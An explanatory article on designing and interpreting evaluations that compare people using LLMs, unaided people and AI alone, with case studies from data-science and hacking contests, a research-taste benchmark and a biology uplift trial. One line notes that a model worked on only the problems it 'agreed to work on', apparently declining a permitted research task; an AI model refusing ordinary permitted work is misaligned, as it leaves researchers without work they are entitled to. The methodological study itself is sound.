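# Human-AI co-creation as an evaluation condition: comparing teams free to use any LLM with unaided humans

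## The four conditions and what their differences mean

In human-AI co-creation, people work on a set of tasks and are free to use any off-the-shelf large language model (LLM). Researchers compare their results with those of people working without an LLM. Sometimes they also test people given one particular AI system, or an AI system working alone. A safety team might run such a comparison to learn whether chatbots would help a novice do something dangerous, while test developers might want to know whether AI systems now perform as well as people.

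An evaluation consists of tasks, a scoring rule, and the people or AI systems that attempt the tasks. Each group or condition in a comparison is called an arm. The human baseline is the human score that researchers compare with an AI system's score. Until a few years ago, it needed little description.

### What "human performance" means now

Published human baselines now differ a good deal in which tools participants could use. Before chatbots, a reader could assume that participants had at most a web browser. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, let participants use pen and paper, a calculator and translation tools, but forbade AI tools and search engines. For *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a test of reasoning about everyday images, six undergraduates worked without LLMs or reverse image search, though they could run limited text searches to check facts such as a landmark's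 location. The human baseline in *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can replicate AI research, came from eight people who held or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They could use ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

The difference matters most when the human score is the headline. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SlackBench*, tested AI agents on questions about a research group's chat messages, documents and code. Under the heading "Human Performance" they report 84.5% for three researchers, against 80.25% for the best agent. The three researchers could use AI tools such as Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and nobody did the tasks without AI. So 84.5% is a score for people with AI. How well people do on these questions by themselves remains unknown, and so does whether the AI tools helped them. The lead over the best agent is shaky too, because the 95% confidence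 interval for the human score runs from 77.0% to 92.0% and takes in the agent's 80.25%. (The lead over most of the other agents, which scored below 66%, is much clearer.)

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, 80.7%, for office tasks spread over thousands of files, where the best AI agent scored roughly 60%. The paper labels the 80.7% "human+tool" in one place and "human-agent collaboration" in another, so readers can at least see that it isn't a score for unaided humans.

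The same ambiguity appears in the capability thresholds that AI developers publish, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many of these thresholds refer to increased human capabilities or expert-level work without specifying whether the humans in the baseline have AI. If LLMs help experts at all, a model will match unaided experts before it matches experts who use LLMs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to state what resources the people in a baseline had.

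### Four scores

Four conditions cover most of the comparisons researchers make. The table assigns a letter to each condition's average score, and the last column shows results from an invented study with a task worth 100 points.

| Average score | Who does the work | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| U (unaided arm) | People without any LLM, though often with ordinary web search | 50 |
| O (co-creation arm) | People who may use any off-the-shelf LLM they like, as much or as little as they like | 62 |
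| S (fixed-system arm) | People who get one specified AI system, version and interface | 58 |
| A (AI-only condition) | An AI system with no human help | 66 |

Individual scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from its group's average.

Studies usually include two or three of the four conditions. The control group in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a good example of an unaided arm. Firewalls blocked all known LLM tools, including the AI overviews on search pages, but participants could still use search engines, databases and online textbooks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides an O score, since programmers could use any AI tool or model, or none if they expected it not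 to help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* has three fixed-system arms, one each for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, plus a control group. Any ordinary benchmark result for a model is an A score, as are the AI-only baselines that *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) compares with 29 competition teams.

### Why chance should decide who gets AI

The effect of AI on a person's score is the difference between their scores with and without it on the same task at the same moment, but nobody can observe both. Comparing people who already use LLMs with people who do not could mix this effect with other differences between the groups, because the users might be younger, keener, or better at the task to begin with.

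Random assignment avoids this problem for groups. If a coin toss decides who may use AI, access doesn't depend on talent, motivation or experience, so the two groups are alike on average, including in traits the researchers didn't measure. The difference between the group averages is then an unbiased estimate of the average of the individual differences, which can't be observed. Small groups can still differ by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for this.

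Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people. In the study by Becker and colleagues, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for nearly all of them. The developers wrote down each task before the flip, so having AI could not change what the task was. On average, they took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Studies that measure how access to AI changes human performance are called uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer and cite this slowdown.

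The AI-only condition (A) has no people to assign. Comparing it with a human arm is fair only if the AI system is given the same tasks and scoring, and defensibly comparable time limits and tools.

### The four contrasts

O−U is the effect of open access, or how much better people do on average because they may use any AI they like. In the invented study it is 62 − 50 = 12 points. It includes everyone in the co-creation arm, even anyone who never opened a chatbot, so it can differ from the effect of use. S−U is the effect of access to one particular system, here 58 − 50 = 8 points.

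Dividing such differences by the standard deviation makes them comparable across tests. The 12 points become 0.8 standard deviations and the 8 points become 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 means that a randomly picked member of the co-creation arm outscores a randomly picked member of the unaided arm about 71% of the time. That is a large effect, though the unaided member still scores higher in about 29% of such pairs.

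O−A measures how much people improve or worsen the result of an AI working alone. Here it is 62 − 66 = −4 points. People in the co-creation arm can score lower than the AI alone, even though they could have submitted an LLM's output unchanged, because they may pick a weaker tool than the one the researchers ran alone, use a strong one badly, or overrule it when it is right.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes that last possibility precise for questions with a right and a wrong answer. It sorts cases by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision are each correct. If the final answer always follows the person and the AI when they agree, O−A equals the share of cases in which the person corrects an AI error minus the share in which the person rejects a correct AI answer.

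The 100 points of the invented task can be treated as 100 such questions. In this example, the person and the AI are both right on 36 of them, only the person on 14, only the AI on 30, and neither on 20, so U = 50 and A = 66. If the final answer sides with the person on 10 of the 14 and with the AI on 16 of the 30, the combined score is 36 + 10 + 16 = 62. Compared with the AI alone, people rescued 10 answers and spoiled 14, which gives the −4. Compared with working unaided, they gained 16 correct answers from the AI and lost 4 of their own, which gives the +12. Always siding with whichever was right would have scored 80, so even people who are much weaker than the AI on average can contribute if they can tell when it is wrong.

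The last contrast, O−max(U, A), compares the combination with the better of its two parts. In the invented study, the AI alone is the better part, so the difference is again −4. Where people alone do better than the AI, the comparison is with U. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an advantage over people alone "human augmentation" and an advantage over both people alone and AI alone "human-AI synergy".

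Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both outcomes with the same design. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. On classifying images of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The researchers supplied the AI in both tasks, so the combined scores are S scores in the notation used here, but the arithmetic is the same. With the reviews, the combination scored 14 points above people alone but 4 below the AI alone. With the birds, it scored 9 points above people alone, who were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, but the experiment did not test this directly.

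"AI helps people" and "people add nothing here" can both be true of the same study. In the invented study, open access to LLMs raises the average score by 12 points but leaves it 4 points below the AI alone. The 12-point gain is the relevant figure when a human has to do the job for legal or safety reasons. An organisation that could hand the whole task to the AI should look at the 4-point gap instead. Individual scores also vary around these averages, and if they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, about four in ten members of the co-creation arm would score above the AI's average of 66.

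In published experiments, too, people with AI typically do better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. The gain over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), and the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The gain may be somewhat overstated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The shortfall rests on only 171 effect sizes because few experiments also scored the AI by itself. Results vary widely between experiments, and the inclusion criteria did not separate tools that the researchers chose from tools that the participants chose, so the pool may mix S and O. Still, the 2024 analysis also found a gain (0.64) and a shortfall (0.23) in an almost entirely different set of studies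 of mostly older kinds of AI.

The fourth contrast has a statistical bias that the others do not. It uses the larger of the estimates of U and A, and because both estimates are noisy, the larger one is too high on average. If both true values were 60 and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the larger estimate would average about 61.1, so a combination whose true value was also 60 would look about a point worse than its parts. The bias shrinks as the gap between U and A grows, and it is negligible when the gap is 16 points.

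### What O stands for

S and A are each tied to a named system, which others can run again as long as the developer keeps that version available. O reflects which tools the participants chose from those on the market at the time of the test and how well they used them, so it can't be attributed to any one model.

Becker and colleagues' organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, began a second round of the programmer study in August 2025, with a similar design and newer tools (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who returned from the first round, access to AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, whereas in the first round it had added 19%. For 47 newly recruited developers, the cut was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either didn't take part or withheld tasks.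 The results therefore can't reliably show how much the tools had improved, but they are a good reason not to quote the 19% as the effect of AI on programmers today.

O can change even if the available models stay the same. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, and one of them expected that a person who had never used generative AI would benefit little from it, but might succeed after six months of practice. U changes too. Another interviewee noted that a control group always has some technology. Programmers had autocomplete and other aids before Copilot, so a measured gain from Copilot is a gain over those. In the invented study, the release of a better chatbot next month would not change the 58 or the 66, but anyone who repeated the co-creation arm might no longer get 62.

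## Choosing the comparison groups

Few studies have the resources to run all four conditions. The conditions a study needs depend on what its designers want to claim, and three questions cover most cases.

| Question | Scores it needs | Claim that fails if one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does access to AI help people? | O and U | Without U, nobody can say that AI raised the scores |
| Could this AI replace the people who do the job now? | A, and either U or O, depending on how those people work | Without the right human arm, nobody can say that the AI does the job as well as they do |
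| Do people still add anything? | O and A | Without A, nobody can say that people improved on what the AI would have produced alone |

The answer to the second question depends on whether the people an AI might replace already use AI. In the invented study, the AI alone (66) beats unaided people (50) by 16 points but people with open access to LLMs (62) by only 4. A firm whose staff use chatbots every day should expect a 4-point gain. Researchers can also end up with the wrong human group for their purpose. METR let its human participants use AI tools in *RE-Bench*, a set of research-engineering tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reuses those results as a human baseline and warns that the human scores may therefore be too high.

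A stronger version of the third claim is that people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. Testing it requires data from O, U and A, and people make the claim more often than they collect that data.

### A competition without an unaided arm

The *AgentDS Technical Report* makes the strong claim and gives enough detail to check it. Its 17 data-science challenges come from six industries and include predicting which patients will return to hospital and which insurance claims are fraudulent. The data are synthetic, and some of the information needed for a good prediction is hidden in images, PDFs or other files outside the main table. Over ten days in October 2025, 80 participants competed in 29 teams. The teams could use any AI tool, which makes this a co-creation arm, and could submit up to 100 times per challenge.

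The challenges use different measures of success, so the organisers turned ranks into scores. If n teams submit to a challenge, the team in place r receives the quantile score

q = (n + 1 − r) / n.

With five submissions, the teams score 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A team that submits nothing scores 0. The organisers average a team's scores within each industry and then across the six industries. Quantile scores make different tasks comparable but discard the margins between teams, so the winner gets 1 however large or small its lead.

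After the contest, the organisers ran eight AI systems on the same challenges. Five were LLMs that had to write a complete program in a single reply. The other three were agents, which could run code, inspect the results and revise. The organisers then worked out where each system would have placed among the teams.

| Entrant | Overall score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9th |
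| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 (single reply) | 0.415 | 11th |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11th |
| GPT-4o (single reply) | 0.183 | 14th |
| Median team | 0.156 | 15th |

(Four systems share 11th place, two of them not shown here, because the organisers ranked each one against the teams only.)

The paper concludes that "Human-AI collaboration outperforms either humans or AI alone." It has no data to support the comparison with humans alone, because every team was free to use AI. Without AI, the best team might have scored far below 0.860 or about the same. A higher score is also possible, since several teams reported that accepting AI-generated approaches uncritically made their results worse.

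The "AI alone" half at least has a comparison, though an uneven one. Each agent had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while teams of up to four people had ten days. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, while the teams could use only models available in October 2025. The shorter time puts the AI at a disadvantage and the newer model helps it, but nobody knows which matters more.

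The task design also puts the AI at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately built challenges on which standard methods do poorly, and they report that the agents mostly fell back on standard methods. The low scores show how the agents perform on tasks of this kind, but the gap might have been different on a random sample of data scientists' daily work.

Challenges that a team did not enter count as zero, so a team that won every challenge in one industry and ignored the other five would score 1/6, or 0.167, which is above the median of 0.156. The median therefore probably depends more on how many challenges teams entered than on how well they did on them. This makes the AI systems look better by comparison, and it helps explain how GPT-4o, an old model answering in one go, could beat the median team. The agents' own scores are a fairer measure, because an AI's quantile score on a challenge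 is the share of submitted human entries that it beat. MorphMind's score of 0.510 means that it beat about half of them on average, which is less impressive than its rank of ninth out of 29.

Counting teams that score nothing can greatly change a reported percentile rank. In the hacking contest described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), the best AI team placed roughly 20th. This put it in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams, but in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved anything.

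The AgentDS conclusion also depends on the strongest teams. Eight of the 29 teams beat MorphMind, although many of the other 21 may simply have skipped challenges. Even if the teams were equally good, the best of 29 scores would look impressive by chance. The top score may still be the relevant one for an organisation that can hire the winners, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary team with AI would add.

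The data show only that eight of 29 teams, with ten days and any AI tool they wanted, outscored the best of three agents that had ten minutes per challenge. The teams' reports also give some clues about what people contributed. Some teams tried fully autonomous agents but abandoned them and steered the AI themselves. Others chose models with slightly worse validation scores because they suspected that the higher-scoring ones would fail on new data.

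The authors acknowledge that this part of their evidence is observational, based on participants' reports, submitted code and the authors' own reading of both. They say a competition doesn't allow controlled experiments on ways of working with AI. They don't list the lack of an unaided group among the limitations. Two of them are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking of the agents, but the affiliation can't easily explain a conclusion that favours people.

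### Matching time and budget

The ten-minute limit raises a general problem, because the choice of time limit can determine which side wins. In *PaperBench*, the AI led at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours. Giving both sides equal time isn't obviously fair either, since an AI can do a lot in an hour and may cost very little.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), a post on the blog joelbkr, METR researchers propose letting the AI work until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost for the same task. Many benchmarks allow far less than this. *WeirdML*, one of their examples, has tasks that would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while the agents spend at most a few dollars per run. A generous limit may not be enough, because agents often stop early. On *PostTrainBench*,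 where an agent has ten hours to improve a language model, several systems quit after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. A designer who wants to know what an AI can do in ten hours may have to restart it, or run it several times and keep the best result.

A comparison with unequal budgets can still be valid. If the AI wins with less time and money, the conclusion stands, because more resources would hardly have made it lose. If it loses with less, as in AgentDS, the result is ambiguous, because the smaller budget may explain the loss.

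Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) report a case of the first kind in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They ran a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, in which teams attack deliberately vulnerable systems and earn points for finding hidden strings of text called flags. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that logged their conversations. Tang and colleagues also ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same 17 new challenges. The best combination solved 12 challenges and would have finished second. It used about a fifth of the cumulative running time and cost $96 in model fees. Because it ranked this high with less time than the human teams, giving it more time could only have strengthened the result.

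Here AI alone did better than most teams that included people with AI, which is roughly the opposite of the AgentDS headline. The logs suggest a reason. Many participants wrote vague prompts or left out details that the assistant needed, whereas the agents wrote their own instructions and chose their own tools. (The human leaderboard isn't a clean co-creation arm, though, since more than half of the competitors were outside the study.)

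The same contest also produced some evidence that people can improve a strong agent's results. The developers of the best agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and helped it try again. It solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 points to 5,700 and moved it from second place to first. But the second attempt alone may explain some of the gain. Nobody reran the agent on those five challenges without help, though this would have taken little extra work.

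In one of the two cases, the human help clearly mattered. The agent had used up its budget trying to open a program with a graphical interface on a machine that had no display. A person told it to analyse the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. In the other, the agent might have succeeded on a second try without help.

### Making the team the tested unit

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together and the main result is their joint score rather than separate human and AI scores. They expect this to steer developers towards AI that helps people rather than replaces them. Centaur evaluations would also test qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability directly, and could use harder and more realistic tasks than existing benchmarks.

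Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that benchmarks that test an AI by itself rarely reward it for asking a good question or admitting uncertainty, though both matter a lot to people working with it. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong. They also point out that tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a bioweapon, already test a human-AI team, and they think looking only at the AI would greatly underestimate the risk.

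These are good reasons to measure team performance, but a team score alone doesn't show what either partner contributed. Suppose the invented study had only its co-creation arm, which averaged 62. Unaided people might also have scored 62, in which case access to AI added nothing, or the AI alone might have scored 62, in which case the people added nothing.

A rising team score does not prove that AI has improved, because the participants may have become better at using it. Kulveit and colleagues call skill at working with AI a particularly important confounder and want researchers to learn to measure it early.

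The advocates accept most of this. On its project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson's group describes the performance Y of a team using model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L),

where K is the AI's budget of tokens (the chunks of text that LLMs process) or computing power, and L is minutes of human time. The group recommends reporting fᵢ(0, L), which is people alone, and fᵢ(K, 0), which is the AI alone, next to the score of the team. It also suggests reporting how much performance changes with one more minute of human time or one more token. In the notation used here, the three scores are U, A and S. (The team score is S and not O because the formula fixes the model.)

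Kulveit and colleagues likewise propose including people alone and AI alone in a first benchmark of this kind. The other two conditions would be people who work with an AI in real time and people who exchange work with it in turns. All four groups would fix real issues from open-source software projects. So the disagreement is mostly about which result to report as the main one, and much less about which groups to include.

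Companies often want to know only which of two models is the better assistant, and they don't need the extra arms for that. They can assign people to the two models at random and compare the team scores, though this won't show whether either model is better than no AI.

Study arms with human participants are expensive, and some researchers replace the person with a weaker LLM. In the seven work tasks of *CentaurBench* (2026), one model writes advice and a weaker model does the work. The result can be compared with what the first model produces by itself. Kulveit and colleagues would use such stand-ins only for quick screening, because simulated users probably show less bias, tiredness and variety than real ones.

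*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided people, people using GitHub Copilot, and Copilot alone. Each of 45 experienced users of AI coding tools attempted four programming tasks, two with Copilot and two without, with an hour for each. The researchers balanced the order and rotated the tasks between conditions. Copilot alone attempted 450 versions of the tasks under a time limit.

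| Condition | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 18.9% (17 of 90 attempts) | 12.1–28.2% |
| AI alone | 0.7% (3 of 450) | 0.2–1.9% |
| People with AI | 31.1% (28 of 90) | 22.5–41.3% |

AgentDS claims this pattern and includes the comparison groups needed to show it. The gain over people alone is 12 percentage points and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The intervals overlap, but each person worked in both conditions, so the test could compare each person's results across the two.

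The AI-only score of 0.7% reflects how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks, so it doesn't measure how good AI was at programming. They accepted a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its test versions and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work to make the tasks slow for unaided people. The AI-only arm was therefore bound to score close to zero, and the human-AI team had a good chance of coming out ahead. The study shows that people and AI do better together on some tasks, but it can't show how common such tasks are. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues expect better agents to solve some of these tasks without help.

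### When participants choose their own division

Competitions seem to offer an easy way to get an unaided arm, since organizers can give the same challenges to one group without AI and another with it. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, did this in November 2025 with a capture-the-flag event called NeuroGrid. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI-assisted teams on 36 challenges over 72 hours. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate. Among the top 5% of each division, the ratio was 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

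The report calls this a controlled comparison, and the challenges and time limit were the same across divisions. But entrants chose their own division, and people who set up an AI agent for a hacking contest may differ from people who sign up just to try it.

Letting entrants choose whether to use AI can distort the measured benefit. Suppose half the entrants are experienced and would score 60 without AI, half are beginners who would score 40, and AI adds 12 points for everyone. With random assignment, the AI division averages 62 and the human-only division 50, so the difference is the true 12 points. If entrants choose instead, and three quarters of the experienced entrants but only a quarter of the beginners pick the AI division, the averages are 67 and 45. The difference is now 22 points, 10 of which come from who joined each division. If the proportions are reversed, the averages are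 57 and 55, and the difference shrinks to 2 points.

More entrants would not help, because the bias stays the same size however many people sign up.

In hacking contests, stronger teams seem more likely to choose to use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports on a 2026 contest in which Hack The Box let teams register AI agents. Only 54 teams registered them, but 17 of those teams finished in the top 25 and 33 in the top 100. The agents may account for some of that success, though Hack The Box doesn't claim this. It interprets the results as a sign that the strongest teams had already made AI part of how they work.

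NeuroGrid's AI and human-only contests may also have drawn different kinds of entrants. Of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge, 54% solved nothing, compared with about 27% of the AI teams. (Hack The Box reports a 73.3% success rate for the AI teams, but its count of 87 out of 120 gives 72.5%.) AI probably helped some weak teams solve their first challenge. But an open contest also attracts people who look at one challenge and leave, and if more of them entered the human-only contest, they lowered its average. Among teams with at least one solution, the solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

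The 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box averaged. It calculated the ratio of solve rates for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, while on a harder one the rates are 5% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. But the average solve rates are 22.5% and 10.5%, so the AI teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges. A few challenges that hardly any human-only team solves can greatly raise the mean ratio.

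Looking only at the top 5% doesn't remove the selection problem, because it picks teams by their results, which AI may have affected. It also leaves very few teams, about six AI teams and 48 human-only ones if the percentages refer to active teams. Comparing the two winners, 36 against 32, is uneven because the human-only winner is the best of 958 teams and the AI winner is the best of 120, and the best of a larger group will usually be better.

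Organisers who can't assign people at random could at least record each entrant's results from earlier contests, before anyone chooses a division, and compare teams with similar records. In the invented study, comparing experienced entrants with experienced ones and beginners with beginners would recover the 12 points. Real entrants also differ in motivation, free time and other things that no record captures, so some bias would probably remain. Organisers should also record team size. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes entering the human-only contest alone and finishing in the top four.

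It is also unclear which condition the AI division represents. Hack The Box describes its members as teams that ran AI agents with a human in the loop. But one entrant, 0ca (2025), calls the event AI-only in *Neurogrid CTF* and came fifth without solving any challenge by hand. 0ca started the agents, watched for them to stop, and prompted them to try something else when they gave up, which is close to an AI-only condition. If other teams worked on the challenges alongside their agents, the 3.2 comes from comparing people without AI to an unknown mixture of O and A.

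## Writing the rule on which AI tools are allowed

A team that leaves everything to its agents and a team that asks a chatbot one question can both enter the AI division of a hacking contest. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases before anyone starts work if they want to know what they measured. Most tool rules fall into four kinds, which the table lists from strictest to loosest.

| Rule | What it measures | What it costs to enforce | How it fails |
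|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | How well people do without an LLM (U) | A lot: blocked websites, supervised devices, and recruits who will accept the ban | People use AI anyway, or the ban also removes ordinary tools |
| AI for some parts of the task | Skill at the remaining parts, given the same AI help with the rest | A lot: someone has to check what passes between the person and the AI | AI help leaks into the parts reserved for people |
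| A menu of models | The effect of access to those models, if there is also an unaided arm | A moderate amount: accounts for everyone, and blocks on all other models | The menu goes out of date, or lacks the tool people would have chosen |
| Anything on the market | How well people do with open access (O) | Little, apart from recording what people use | Participants get very different kinds and amounts of help |

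### Banning all AI

Banning AI tools produces an unaided score, but whoever writes the rule still has to decide what counts as AI. Autocomplete, machine translation and search engines that match questions to documents by meaning are borderline cases.

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment from the summer of 2025 that shows why the boundary between allowed and banned tools matters. Seven people translated ordinary mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They did three problems in a week with only a text editor and Lean, and three in a week when they could use any AI-based online resource. The order of the weeks was random. Access to the AI tools raised the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50) and had no clear effect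 on the time taken.

In the no-tools week, participants also could not use LeanSearch, a search engine that finds existing theorems from a description in everyday language. One participant said they missed it most. Some of the 30 points may therefore come from losing a search engine rather than an LLM. To measure the effect of LLMs alone, the researchers would have had to allow LeanSearch in both weeks or in neither.

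A ban works better if it names what people may still use. It could read, "Do not use chatbots, coding assistants, AI agents or AI summaries in search results. You may use ordinary web search and the programs on this list." Collins and colleagues dealt with questions about what counted as AI as participants raised them. That is manageable with seven people, but in a study of several hundred, some will guess instead of asking.

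Bans also make recruitment harder, as METR found in its second study of programmers.

### Allowing AI for part of the work

Researchers sometimes want to measure one skill within a larger task. A scientist with good ideas and poor programming skills will get poor results, and the results alone won't show whether the ideas or the programming caused them. A split rule addresses this by giving everyone the same AI help with one part of the task and banning AI help with the rest.

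*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used such a rule to test how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark has eight problems from AI research, such as choosing the training data for a language model. The human or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the program and reports the results, and the human or model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time.

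The human results come from 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

Two other LLMs enforced the boundary. One checked each proposed experiment before the coder saw it, and rejected proposals that dictated code or were so vague that the coder would have had to make research decisions. The other rejected reports in which the coder interpreted the results or suggested what to do next.

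This was harder for the people than for the models. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 out of about 49 proposals, compared with 0.5 out of 24 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. The rejections probably did little damage, because they used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. But people have to work in an unfamiliar way under a split rule, and a short practice task before the real one would help.

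The main result is a ratio called the compute multiplier:

M = C(expert) / C(model).

To calculate it, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores. The side that ended there counts as having used its whole budget of 40 hours, and the other side counts only the hours it needed to reach that score. If a model takes 20 hours to match the experts' final score, M is 40/20 = 2. Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), averaged over the seven problems it agreed to work on. (For the newest models the calculation has an extra step, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with an earlier model first and then convert the result.)

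Both sides had the same programmer, so differences in programming skill can't explain this lead. The split therefore isolates how each side chooses and interprets experiments, at least on problems of this kind.

Jaffe and Sherburn's "expert baseline" is the score of people who had AI help. An AI wrote all the experiment code, and all 24 experts asked another LLM about the coder's progress, with a median of 28 questions per attempt. In the notation used here, the baseline is closest to S, the score of people with one specified AI system, except that the experts could use AI for only part of the job. The baseline also uses the best human attempt at each problem rather than an average.

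Jaffe and Sherburn say that the 2.30 multiplier holds only relative to the coder, the budget, the set of tasks and the skill of these experts. Opus 5.5's lead might have been much larger against experts with no AI at all, who would have had to write their own code. It might shrink or disappear against experts who can also discuss their ideas with a chatbot, as many researchers now do.

The split could also have distorted the results by keeping the experimenter away from the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.84 under the split and 0.80 without it, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). This is reassuring, but the interval allows a fair-sized effect in either direction. The check also covered only one model, and human experts might react differently to not seeing the code.

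It would be hard to detect whether experts in the unaided group had used a chatbot. They had internet access and worked for a median of 67 hours, and one private question to a chatbot could have given them an idea for an experiment. If some of them did this, the baseline is too high and the model's lead over unaided expert judgment is larger than reported.

### Offering a menu of models

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a menu in the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial tested whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first took a four-hour course in LLM use that didn't favour any company's products. The researchers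 then randomly assigned 77 people to work with LLMs and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and could switch between models or use several at once. Active Site picked these three companies because their models did best on biology benchmarks. It blocked all others, including Grok and GitHub Copilot, so that participants would get help of more similar quality. It also provided the models without safety classifiers, the filters that stop the public versions from answering dangerous questions.

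The menu changed during the trial. GPT-5 joined it on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, in the final week. The results belong to this changing mixture and not to any single model. (The usage logs show that no company's models accounted for more than half of the use.)

The main outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show that LLMs didn't help.

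When Active Site planned the trial, its pilot simulations suggested completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people against 31 in groups of this size. A panel of subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far too high. Because so few people succeeded, the ratio of the completion rate with LLMs to the rate without them is 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the completion rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

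If ten people in the LLM group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the trial's statistical test would still have given p = 0.14, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The LLM group would have needed 13 finishers to reach that threshold. Active Site calculated that a trial like this would detect a true doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time.

Partial progress is more informative here, because many more people made some. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. (These are not 22 independent pieces of evidence, since the same people took them, usually one after the other.)

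The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that LLMs give any benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

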